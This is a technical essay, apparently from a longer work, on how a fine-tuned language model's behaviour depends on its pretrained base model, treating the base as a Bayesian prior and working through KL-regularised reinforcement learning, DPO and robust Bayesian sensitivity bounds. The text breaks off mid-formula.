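# How far a fine-tuned language model's behaviour depends on its pretrained base model

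## Base models, fine-tuning and what "prior" means

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two phases. During *pretraining*, they train the network to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of general text, which produces a *base model*. During *post-training*, often called fine-tuning, they train the base model further until it behaves as they want, usually as an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The finished model's behaviour could therefore depend on both phases.

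Statisticians start from a *prior*, a probability distribution fixed before they see the evidence, and combine it with the evidence to reach a *posterior*. When the evidence is thin, or favours a conclusion the prior treated as very unlikely, the choice of prior can determine the result. If a base model works like a prior and post-training like evidence, the tools statisticians use to measure that dependence might also work for language models.

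### One prompt through the training stages

Take the prompt "What is the capital of France?"

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining begins with random parameters, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Developers then adjust the parameters $\theta$ to raise the probability of each token in the training text given the tokens before it. Written out, as in *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the quantity to maximise is

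$$\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1}; \theta).$$

Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a whole response gives the probability of that response. A base model therefore defines a probability distribution over everything that might follow a prompt, including text that doesn't answer it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the France prompt as an example. A base model might continue it with questions about the capital of Germany and then of Italy, which extends the pattern. Lambert also gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with fragments about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, gives Bush's name and his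 dates in office, then stops.

Post-training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses and continue next-token training, but only on the responses. Special markers show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The learning rate, which scales each change to the parameters, is typically ten to a hundred times smaller than in pretraining. After fine-tuning, the model is likely to continue the France prompt with "The capital of France is Paris."

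*Preference training* comes next, and here people compare responses. One response might be the bare word "Paris" and another a full sentence, and a rater picks the better one. Developers then train a *reward model* to predict such choices. It is usually a language model itself, with an extra output that produces a single score. The standard assumption, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ with probability

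$$\sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores. A lead of 2 points means an 88% chance of winning the comparison.

The scores then drive reinforcement learning: the model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a model that optimises it too hard can drift into nonsense. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed *reference model*, with a coefficient β that sets how strong the penalty is. Lambert notes that this reference is most often the model after supervised fine-tuning. (A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation or DPO, learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model.)

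For some prompts, a program can check the response, so nobody needs to judge it. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses such a program to assign the reward, for example 1 if the response names Paris and 0 if it does not. Developers mostly apply this to mathematics and code. One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and the program checks for 77. For code, the program runs tests. A request to explain opportunity cost has no such check, so it still needs a reward model. Checkable rewards are harder to exploit, and many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty on drift.

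The amount and order of training vary between models. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose approach others followed, used roughly 10,000 supervised examples, comparisons on 33,000 prompts and reinforcement learning on another 31,000. Tülu 3 used about a million supervised examples and a million preference pairs, then only around 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1's developers ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until it converged, went back to supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

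A base model may already have had some training on assistant-like text, so the boundary between base model and assistant is also less clean than the definitions suggest. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose whole training history is public. They pretrained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then "midtrained" it on 100 billion more, in a mixture that deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning.

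### Bayes' rule on the log-odds scale

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for combining a prior with evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds. If a claim has probability $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$. Evidence multiplies the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

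$$\text{posterior log-odds} = \text{prior log-odds} + \log(\text{likelihood ratio}).$$

Suppose 1% of the pages in a collection come from mathematics textbooks, and those pages are 20 times as likely as the others to contain the word "lemma". Someone draws a page at random and finds the word on it. The prior log-odds that the page comes from a mathematics textbook are log(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6. The evidence adds log 20, or about 3.0. The total is −1.6, which corresponds to a probability of 17%.

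The same word on a page adds 3.0 to the log-odds whatever share of the collection comes from mathematics textbooks, but the resulting probability depends on that share. If half the pages come from mathematics textbooks, the log-odds rise from 0 to 3.0, and the probability is 95%. If one page in a million does, the probability is about 0.002%. Rewards in the Bradley–Terry model are also on the log-odds scale, since the difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds that a rater prefers the first.

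### How far apart two distributions are

Judging whether a different base model would have mattered requires a measure of how much two distributions over responses differ. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when no response is possible under both. If the distance is 0.05, the frequency of any kind of response, however defined, differs by at most five percentage points.

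*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) looks at ratios of probabilities instead. For a fine-tuned model $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Developers estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses from the fine-tuned model and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to them. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Swapping the two models generally changes the result, so the term "KL distance" is imprecise. The penalty on drift is this divergence multiplied by β.

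The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose a model either answers the France prompt or lists more questions, and fine-tuning brings the probability of answering to 0.99 from various starting points:

| Probability of answering, reference model | Probability of answering, fine-tuned model | Total variation distance | KL divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
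| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.50 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 13.62 |

Between the last two rows, total variation distance barely changes, while KL divergence triples because it depends more on how improbable the behaviour was to begin with. Both measures can still be small when a rare behaviour becomes much more common. If the probability of a harmful response rises a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a thousand, total variation distance is about 0.001 and KL divergence about 0.006 nats.

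The *support* of a distribution is everything to which it gives non-zero probability, and the *tail* is the part of the support that gets very little. If the reference model gives a response exactly zero probability and the fine-tuned model does not, the KL divergence is infinite. This doesn't happen with standard language models, because the function that produces their next-token probabilities never outputs zero. Practically any string is therefore in the support, so it is more useful to ask how far out in the tail a string lies.

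### Three things called "the prior"

People who argue about whether the prior matters in fine-tuning do not all mean the same thing by the word.

In its most literal use, "prior" means the distribution over responses to a prompt. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the pretrained model's probabilities for pieces of text as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The posterior is then the tilted distribution, which multiplies each piece of text's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. One can measure this prior by sampling from the model many times or by reading off the probability of a given response. When developers measure drift from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, the prior is that model's distribution, and the base model affects it only indirectly.

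Others use "prior" to mean a distribution over *personas*, the characters that a base model can imitate. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A person who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because their values stay the same. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses a related term, "alignment prior", for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model produces when it acts as a particular persona.

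If personas are a good description, they connect to the distribution over responses through a weighted average:

$$P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{k} P(\text{persona } k \mid \text{prompt}) \; P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}, \text{persona } k).$$

Two base models could produce the same left-hand side for every prompt tested, but from different personas. Claims about this prior are harder to test because the persona weights can't be read directly from the outputs.

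"Prior" can also mean the bias of a network and its training procedure towards some functions over others. Usually many parameter settings fit the training data equally well, and this bias determines which one training reaches. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, discusses this as implicit regularisation, in which the network's parameterisation and the path of training favour certain solutions even though the objective includes no preference for them. For example, suppose the only requirement on two parameters $a$ and $b$ is that $a + b = 2$. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting with both at zero, changes them equally and stops at $a = b = 1$, although $a = 2$, $b = 0$ fits just as well. Such a bias belongs to the architecture and optimiser as much as to any particular base model, and sampling responses before fine-tuning does not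 reveal it.

From here on, "prior" means the distribution over responses to a prompt unless the text names one of the other two.

### The two questions

A fine-tuned model's behaviour depends on its base model to the extent that it would change if the base model were different and the post-training data, reward, algorithm and amount of training stayed the same. For some outcomes the change is large. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a project called OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement-learning recipe produced strong gains in reasoning on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, and failed entirely on Llama. The book attributes the difference to midtraining, saying that the Qwen model already corrected its own mistakes occasionally, so reinforcement learning had a behaviour to amplify. Separate experiments are needed to tell whether honesty, or willingness to accept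 correction, depends on the base model as much as this reasoning capability does.

A wanted behaviour that the base model almost never produces starts far below zero on the log-odds scale, so it takes a great deal of evidence to make it common. Reinforcement learning faces a further practical difficulty because it learns from the model's own attempts and cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, calls it "a sculptor, not a source" for this reason. Supervised fine-tuning is less affected because people or other models supply the responses.

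Both questions bear on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because developers inspect and adjust post-training more closely than the distribution it starts from. As Tice and colleagues point out, alignment research has concentrated on post-training, on the assumption that pretraining provides a fairly neutral starting point. For Olmo 3, for example, Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model and about 9 on post-training, yet it was the post-training stages that they ran several times with different settings. Their main tests of the base model cover mathematics, code and question answering, but not how it behaves when it plays an assistant. Outsiders have less information about the open-weight models that most researchers use for reinforcement learning, because their developers had not disclosed the pretraining data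 as of late 2025.

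## How the base distribution enters the fine-tuned model

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an exact solution on paper, and the reference model appears in it explicitly. For a prompt $x$, let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the reference model gives to response $y$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward. Developers want the distribution $\pi$ that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

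$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

### Deriving the tilted distribution

The KL divergence is itself an average over $\pi$, so the two terms combine into one sum. Taking out a factor of $\beta$ and writing $r/\beta$ as $\log \exp(r/\beta)$ gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

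The numerator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, fixes that and produces the tilted distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}.$$

Substituting it back leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So $J$ has a single maximum, at $\pi = \pi^*$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the derivation in this form.

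Here is the formula at work on the France prompt, with invented rewards, only three possible responses and β = 0.1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Tilted probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More questions | 60% | −0.1 | 0.37 | 17.5% |
| "Paris" | 30% | 0 | 1 | 23.8% |
| Full sentence | 10% | 0.2 | 7.39 | 58.7% |

The full sentence starts out a third as likely as the bare word and ends up about 2.5 times as likely, because its factor is 7.39 times as large. The list of questions has the lowest reward but still ends up with a probability of 17.5%, because the reference model gave it such a high probability.

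### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues connect this to Bayes' rule by turning the reward into a likelihood. They assume that rewards are never positive and define an event, "this text is optimal", with probability $\exp(r(y))$ given text $y$. Conditioning the reference model on that event multiplies $\pi_0(y)$ by $\exp(r(y))$ and normalizes the result, which gives the tilted distribution with β = 1. Other values of β rescale the reward. For example, if the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

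Training then amounts to *variational inference*, a standard method that searches a restricted family of distributions (here, those the network can represent) for the closest match to a posterior. This description is useful partly because it distinguishes failures caused by a wrong target from failures caused by approximating the target badly.

The developer stipulates the evidence, rather than observing it, by choosing a reward and a β. It's debatable whether a posterior is the right target, though the algebra holds either way. A critic could say that if the reward were perfect and one response were best, the model should always give that response, and that keeping some of the reference model's other habits is a hack. Korbak and colleagues reply that a spread of responses would still be useful, for instance for measuring the model's uncertainty. If the reward is imperfect, there is a further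 reason to stay close to the reference model, because the reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar text.

### Why direct preference optimisation has the same target

DPO has no separate reward model, so it might seem to escape the formula. It doesn't, because Rafailov and colleagues derived it by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

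In the Bradley–Terry model only the difference between two rewards matters, and $\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ becomes

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}\right).$$

DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the model being trained and adjusts that model until these probabilities match the recorded choices. If raters choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes and there are enough comparisons, the best fit is the tilted distribution for the raters' reward.

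Real datasets often contain one judgement per pair, so the recorded preference for the winner is 100%, which no finite reward gap fits exactly. Zhao points out that the DPO loss can keep widening the gap on nearly separable data, and that a variant called IPO sets a finite target for this reason. Without such a target, how far the model moves may depend more on the length of training than on β.

### The log-odds identity

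Questions about alignment usually concern a class of responses, such as honest ones, more than any single string. Call the class $A$. Summing the tilted distribution over $A$, doing the same for everything else and dividing makes $Z$ cancel again:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{1-\pi^*(A)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(A)}{1-\pi_0(A)} + \log\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta} \mid A]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{not } A]}.$$

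If every response in the class has a reward $\Delta$ higher than every response outside it, the last term is $\Delta/\beta$. The fine-tuned log-odds then equal the reference log-odds plus this reward term, so if two reference models' log-odds differ by 3, they still differ by 3 after fine-tuning.

Suppose the reference model produces the class 10% of the time and β is 0.1. Raising that rate to 99% means raising the log-odds from −2.20 to 4.60. This increase of 6.79 requires an advantage of 0.68 reward units. That is a mild preference, since under the Bradley–Terry model a rater would choose a response from the class over one from outside it only 66% of the time.

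| Reference probability | Probability after an advantage of 0.68 | Advantage needed for 99% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.46 |
| 10% | 99% | 0.68 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.92 |

The second model in the table fails about nine times as often as the first, which is the same as the ratio between the reference models' odds. In a short test, though, the two would look almost equally good.

When rewards vary within a class, the reward term also depends on how often the reference model produces the class's best members, because the term averages $\exp(r/\beta)$ and not the reward itself. Suppose 1% of the responses in the class earn 1 and all other responses, inside the class or out, earn 0. The class's average advantage is only 0.01, which would add 0.1 to the log-odds if every member had it. The actual addition is 5.4, nearly all of it from the best 1%. "One for one" is therefore exact only if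 the mix of responses inside and outside the class stays fixed.

### β as the weight of evidence

In ordinary statistics a prior matters less as data accumulate, because each independent observation adds its own log likelihood ratio while the prior log-odds stay fixed. After enough observations, people with very different priors agree. The reward term in the formula does not accumulate in this way. It is $\Delta/\beta$, and the developer fixes β in advance. A β of 0.1 has the same effect as counting one piece of evidence ten times.

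Training for longer does not add to that count. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states that the gap between the current value of the objective and the best possible value is exactly β times the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$. More optimisation therefore brings the model closer to $\pi^*$, which contains the prior at full strength. Collecting more human comparisons doesn't weaken the prior either, because it makes the estimate of the reward more precise without making a mild preference stronger.

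The balance between the reward and the base distribution depends on β. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. At 0.5, raising a class of responses from 10% to 99% probability takes a reward advantage of 3.4, enough for a rater to choose that class 97% of the time.

As β tends to zero, any fixed difference in reward eventually outweighs any finite difference in prior log-odds. If a single response has the highest reward, it gets all the probability. Ties are normal, however, when a program marks responses right or wrong. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the limit is then the prior restricted to correct responses. The prior no longer affects whether a response is correct, but it fully determines the relative probabilities of the correct ones. In the paper's toy example, the base model gives three correct responses probabilities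 of 10%, 22% and 18%, and two wrong ones 25% each. In the limit, the correct responses have probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%.

This limit differs from setting β to exactly zero. With no penalty, every distribution over correct responses earns the maximum reward, even one that always produces the same response, so the objective doesn't favour any of them over the others.

If the base model gives a response zero probability, the formula does too for any positive β, because zero multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ is zero. In practice, a language model makes such a response very rare rather than impossible, and that case needs separate treatment.

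### Stopping early or dropping the penalty

Training runs rarely reach $\pi^*$. When a run that began at the reference model stops early, its starting point generally affects the result more than the formula implies. In the simplest model, training adjusts the log-odds of a class directly. The first policy-gradient step is then proportional to $\Delta\, p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current probability of the class. This is 0.09Δ at 10% and about 0.01Δ at 1%, so a model that starts at 1% initially falls further behind one that starts at 10%.

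Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. Korbak and colleagues list this pattern as unexplained by their account. Tilted distributions show the same pattern if the reference model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. The gain in reward is then $s^2/\beta$ and the divergence is $s^2/2\beta^2$, so the gain equals $s$ times the square root of twice the divergence. A run stopped early may therefore resemble a finished run with a larger β. This indirect evidence is weak, though, because almost any smooth training path gives a similar curve over short distances.

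Dropping the penalty has the opposite effect, at least on whether a response earns reward. An intermediate case shows why. Some variants of GRPO, a common algorithm that scores several responses to a prompt against one another, measure the penalty from the current model instead of a fixed reference, as *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes. If each round reached its optimum, it would multiply the probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ again, and after $n$ rounds

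$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(n\, r(x,y)/\beta).$$

Evidence now accumulates as it does in statistics. If each round adds 1 to the log-odds, a class that starts at 10% passes 99% after 7 rounds, and one that starts at 1% does so after 10. The prior affects only how long this takes, provided that the model samples the class at all. In a mathematical model of training with an unreliable checker, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) likewise finds that the probability of bad responses goes to 0 or 1 without a KL penalty but settles at a single intermediate value with one.

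The base model's influence is harder to predict among responses that earn the same reward. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, with right-or-wrong rewards and no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. The model matched the accuracy of supervised fine-tuning but stayed much closer to its starting point. When they compared four training methods on the chemistry task, the two that learned from the model's own samples moved it least, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers. They also prove that policy gradient ends at the fully correct distribution closest to the starting model. But the proof only covers right-or-wrong rewards and a convex family of distributions, which neural networks generally don't form.

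Plain gradient steps can also exaggerate the base model's preferences. When training adjusts each response's score directly, a correct response's score rises in proportion to the response's current probability. The score of a correct response at 30% rises three times as much as that of one at 10%, so the gap between them widens. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the expected-reward objective itself, and treats the KL penalty as a countermeasure that needs careful tuning.

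A base model seems to have less influence on tasks it can't already do. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. They prove that if only the answer earns a reward, this text can move arbitrarily far from human language while the expected reward never falls. The proof shows that such drift is possible, but not that it is usual. In their experiments, when the base model lacked the required behaviour, drift was greater under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. Separate runs from the same model and data also developed different language, so the shared starting point did not determine how the model came to write. However, they measured distance from human language, which is not a direct measure of distance from the base model.

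### Fitting examples instead of tilting

Supervised fine-tuning has a different optimum, the distribution that the examples came from, which does not depend on $\pi_0$. It minimises the KL divergence from the examples to the model, so the average is over fixed data rather than the model's own responses. Lambert describes this as the difference between imitating and generating. With unlimited examples, a sufficiently flexible network and training to convergence, two different base models would end up giving the same distribution of responses to the prompts that the data cover. Dependence on the base shrinks as the number of examples grows.

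How far the model has to move from its base depends on the training examples. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a small network that classified handwritten digits as even or odd, counting any digit of the same parity as a correct label. Supervised training on arbitrary correct labels moved the network further from its starting point than reinforcement learning did. But when they chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs, supervised training preserved its earlier abilities better than reinforcement learning did.

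Real fine-tuning uses limited data and small learning rates, so it stops well short of that optimum. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, reports that using human feedback from the start of pretraining tended to work better than using it only in supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning does not erase the differences between base models, since the timing should not have mattered if it did.

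### Limits of the network

The derivation allows $\pi$ to be any distribution, but a network can represent only some distributions. When the network cannot represent $\pi^*$, a small β can produce a mix of correct responses very different from the reference model's. Dymetman compares two candidates in his five-response example. One is correct 93% of the time and almost matches the reference model's proportions among correct responses. The other is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single response. With his numbers, the second scores higher on the objective once β falls below about 0.064. If the network can represent only those two, lowering β past that point leads to collapse onto one response and loses the reference model's proportions, though the base model may still influence which response dominates.

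Raising β only partly preserves the reference distribution. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked the KL divergence in both directions during training. A larger β sharply reduced the penalised divergence, from the fine-tuned model to the reference, but the divergence from the reference to the fine-tuned model fell much more slowly. This second divergence is large when the fine-tuned model rarely gives responses that the reference model often gives, so parts of the reference distribution were still disappearing under a strong penalty.

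The formula also treats each prompt separately and leaves the model's responses unchanged for a prompt with no reward. A network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on some prompts can change its responses to others. Shenfeld and colleagues tested their fine-tuned Qwen models on unrelated benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning lowered those scores substantially as the new skill improved, while reinforcement learning hardly changed them. Fine-tuning, especially supervised fine-tuning, can therefore make a model's behaviour depend less on its base even on tasks it wasn't fine-tuned for.

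### A reference model that is not the base model

When $\pi_0$ is the supervised fine-tuned model, the one-for-one rule applies to that model's log-odds, and the base model affects the result only through whatever difference remains after supervised fine-tuning. When no such model is available, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute on the preferred responses.

Two base models that give a wanted behaviour 10% and 0.1% of the time differ by 4.7 in log-odds. If supervised fine-tuning brings them to 60% and 50%, the gap falls to 0.4, and the KL penalty preserves that smaller gap. On prompts like those in the supervised data, dependence on the raw base model should therefore be much weaker than it first appears from the formula. This follows from the algebra and from how supervised fine-tuning works. Measuring how much of the gap survives requires experiments that vary the base model and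 keep the later training the same.

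## Measuring sensitivity with robust Bayesian analysis

We can calculate how a given change in the reference model affects the tilted distribution, so this part of the question about base models needs no experiment. Statisticians make the same kind of calculation for priors. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The analyst replaces a single prior with a class of priors that all seem reasonable, computes a posterior from each and reports the range. If the range is narrow, the choice of prior hardly matters. David Ríos Insua and Fabrizio Ruggeri edited a volume of these methods, *Robust Bayesian Analysis*, in 2000.

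In a standard textbook example, an expert believes that an unknown quantity is as likely to be positive as negative and has a 50% chance of lying between −1 and 1. Both a normal distribution and a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, fit those beliefs. If a measurement with a standard error of 1 gives a value of 1, the posterior mean is 0.69 under the normal prior and 0.52 under the Cauchy. If it gives a value of 10, the posterior means are 6.87 and 9.80. The expert's stated beliefs aren't enough to choose between these last two answers, because they describe the middle of the distribution and a measurement of 10 lies far out in the tail.

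The tilted distribution has the form of a posterior, with exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood, so theorems that statisticians proved about posteriors for ordinary data also apply to it. The figures for fine-tuning come from substituting exp(r/β) for the likelihood in those theorems. They are therefore calculated for the optimum of KL-regularised training, not measured on trained models.

### A behaviour with a rate of one in a million

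Suppose that one in a million of the reference model's responses to some prompt shows a wanted behaviour. Suppose also that each of these earns 1.38 reward units more than any other response, and that β is 0.1. The reward factor, $e^{13.8}$, is then about a million. This almost exactly offsets the behaviour's rarity, so the fine-tuned model shows the behaviour about 50% of the time.

Small changes to the reference model then have very different effects:

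| Change to the reference model | Total variation distance | New reference rate | Fine-tuned rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 in a million | 50% |
| Double the behaviour's probability | 0.000001 | 2 in a million | 67% |
| Halve it | 0.0000005 | 1 in 2 million | 33% |
| Cut it a thousandfold | 0.000001 | 1 in a billion | 0.1% |
| Delete it | 0.000001 | 0 | 0% |
| Replace a tenth of the other responses with equally rewarded ones | 0.1 | 1 in a million | 50% |

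The last change moves 100,000 times as much probability as the deletion, yet it does not change the rate of the behaviour. Sampling would probably not reveal the deletion, because a tester who draws 10,000 responses from the original reference model has a 99% chance of seeing no example of the behaviour, and the altered model would also produce none. A language model can't rule a response out completely, but cutting the response's probability a thousandfold has almost the same effect as deleting it.

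### The local derivative

If the rewards stay fixed, and so does the mix of responses inside and outside a class $A$, any change in the class's reference log-odds produces an equal change in its fine-tuned log-odds. A small change in log-odds is the change in probability divided by $p(1-p)$, so

$$\frac{d\pi^*(A)}{d\pi_0(A)} = \frac{\pi^*(A)\,(1-\pi^*(A))}{\pi_0(A)\,(1-\pi_0(A))}.$$

This formula comes from differentiating the log-odds identity. In the one-in-a-million example, it gives 0.25 divided by 0.000001, or 250,000. An increase of one in a hundred million in the reference rate therefore adds a quarter of a percentage point to the fine-tuned rate. The derivative is only a rough guide for larger changes. For example, it predicts that halving the reference rate lowers the fine-tuned rate by 12.5 points, but the true drop is 16.7 points.

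With the same reward factor of a million, the derivative depends heavily on how common the behaviour was at the start:

| Reference rate | Fine-tuned rate | Derivative | Fine-tuned rate if the reference rate halves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.0% | 980,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 250,000 | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 98 | 98.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.99% | 0.01 | 99.98% |

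When the reward strongly favours a behaviour that starts at 1%, the exact starting rate barely affects the fine-tuned rate. The derivative of the fine-tuned rate with respect to the starting rate can also be tiny when the reward discourages the behaviour. If a harmful response starts at 1% and the reward divides its odds by 10,000, raising the starting rate to 2% adds only about one in a million to the fine-tuned rate. The harmful response still becomes twice as common, which matters if a single occurrence is a disaster.

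### Sprungk's bound

The derivative covers only changes in how often the class occurs. Sprungk (2020), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proved a bound that holds for every possible change to the prior. The theorem requires a likelihood that never exceeds one. Subtracting the highest available reward, $r_{\max}$, from all rewards meets this condition and leaves the tilted distribution unchanged. The scaled likelihood is $L(y) = \exp((r(y)-r_{\max})/\beta)$, and $\bar Z$ denotes its average over the reference model's responses. If another reference model $\pi_0'$ leads to the fine-tuned distribution $\pi^{*\prime}$, then

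$$d_{\text{TV}}(\pi^*, \pi^{*\prime}) \le \frac{2}{\bar Z}\, d_{\text{TV}}(\pi_0, \pi_0').$$

$\bar Z$ is large when typical reference responses do nearly as well as the best possible response. If the reference model gives a top-scoring response half the time, $\bar Z$ is at least 0.5, and fine-tuning can increase the total variation distance at most fourfold. In the one-in-a-million example, the desired behaviour contributes one millionth to the average and all other responses together contribute another millionth, so $\bar Z$ is two millionths and the multiplier is a million.

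For the deletion, this gives an upper bound of 1 on the change in the fine-tuned model, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1. The actual change is 0.5, half the bound, so no proof could replace $2/\bar Z$ with anything below $1/\bar Z$.

The multiplier can be large even when the derivative is small, because Sprungk's theorem also covers changes in *which* responses the model gives. For the behaviour with a reference rate of 1%, the derivative is 0.01, but $\bar Z$ is about 0.01, so the multiplier is 200. Suppose a second reference model also shows the behaviour 1% of the time but in entirely different words. The two reference models are 0.01 apart in total variation, while the fine-tuned models are almost 1 apart, because nearly all their responses show the behaviour and they share none of those responses. Both fine-tuned models show the wanted behaviour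 99.99% of the time, so the difference between them counts as sensitivity to the base model only if the wording matters.

Sprungk notes that sensitivity rises as the evidence grows stronger. This is compatible with the standard result that people with different priors eventually agree, because that result requires every prior to give some probability to the neighbourhood of the truth. A tiny change in total variation can remove all of a prior's probability there, and no amount of data can then restore it. Lowering β in the example also raises sensitivity. At β = 0.05 the reward factor is a trillion and the fine-tuned rate is 99.9999%. Halving the reference rate now makes no visible difference, but deleting the behaviour still takes the fine-tuned rate to zero, so the largest possible effect of a one-in-a-million change has doubled.

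### Contaminated priors and Huber's bounds

Statisticians often consider a narrower class of alternatives, in which the prior keeps a share $1-\varepsilon$ of its weight and some other distribution $Q$ supplies the remaining ε:

$$\pi_0^{\varepsilon} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0 + \varepsilon\, Q.$$

Peter Huber worked out in 1973 how far such contamination can move the posterior probability of an event. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures and the Relationship to Prior-Data Conflict*, state and prove his result. In the notation of fine-tuning, if $Q$ can be any distribution at all, the highest and lowest possible probabilities of the class $A$ are

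$$\pi^*_{\text{upper}}(A) = \frac{\pi^*(A) + \varepsilon^* R(A)}{1 + \varepsilon^* R(A)}, \qquad \pi^*_{\text{lower}}(A) = \frac{\pi^*(A)}{1 + \varepsilon^* R(A^c)}.$$

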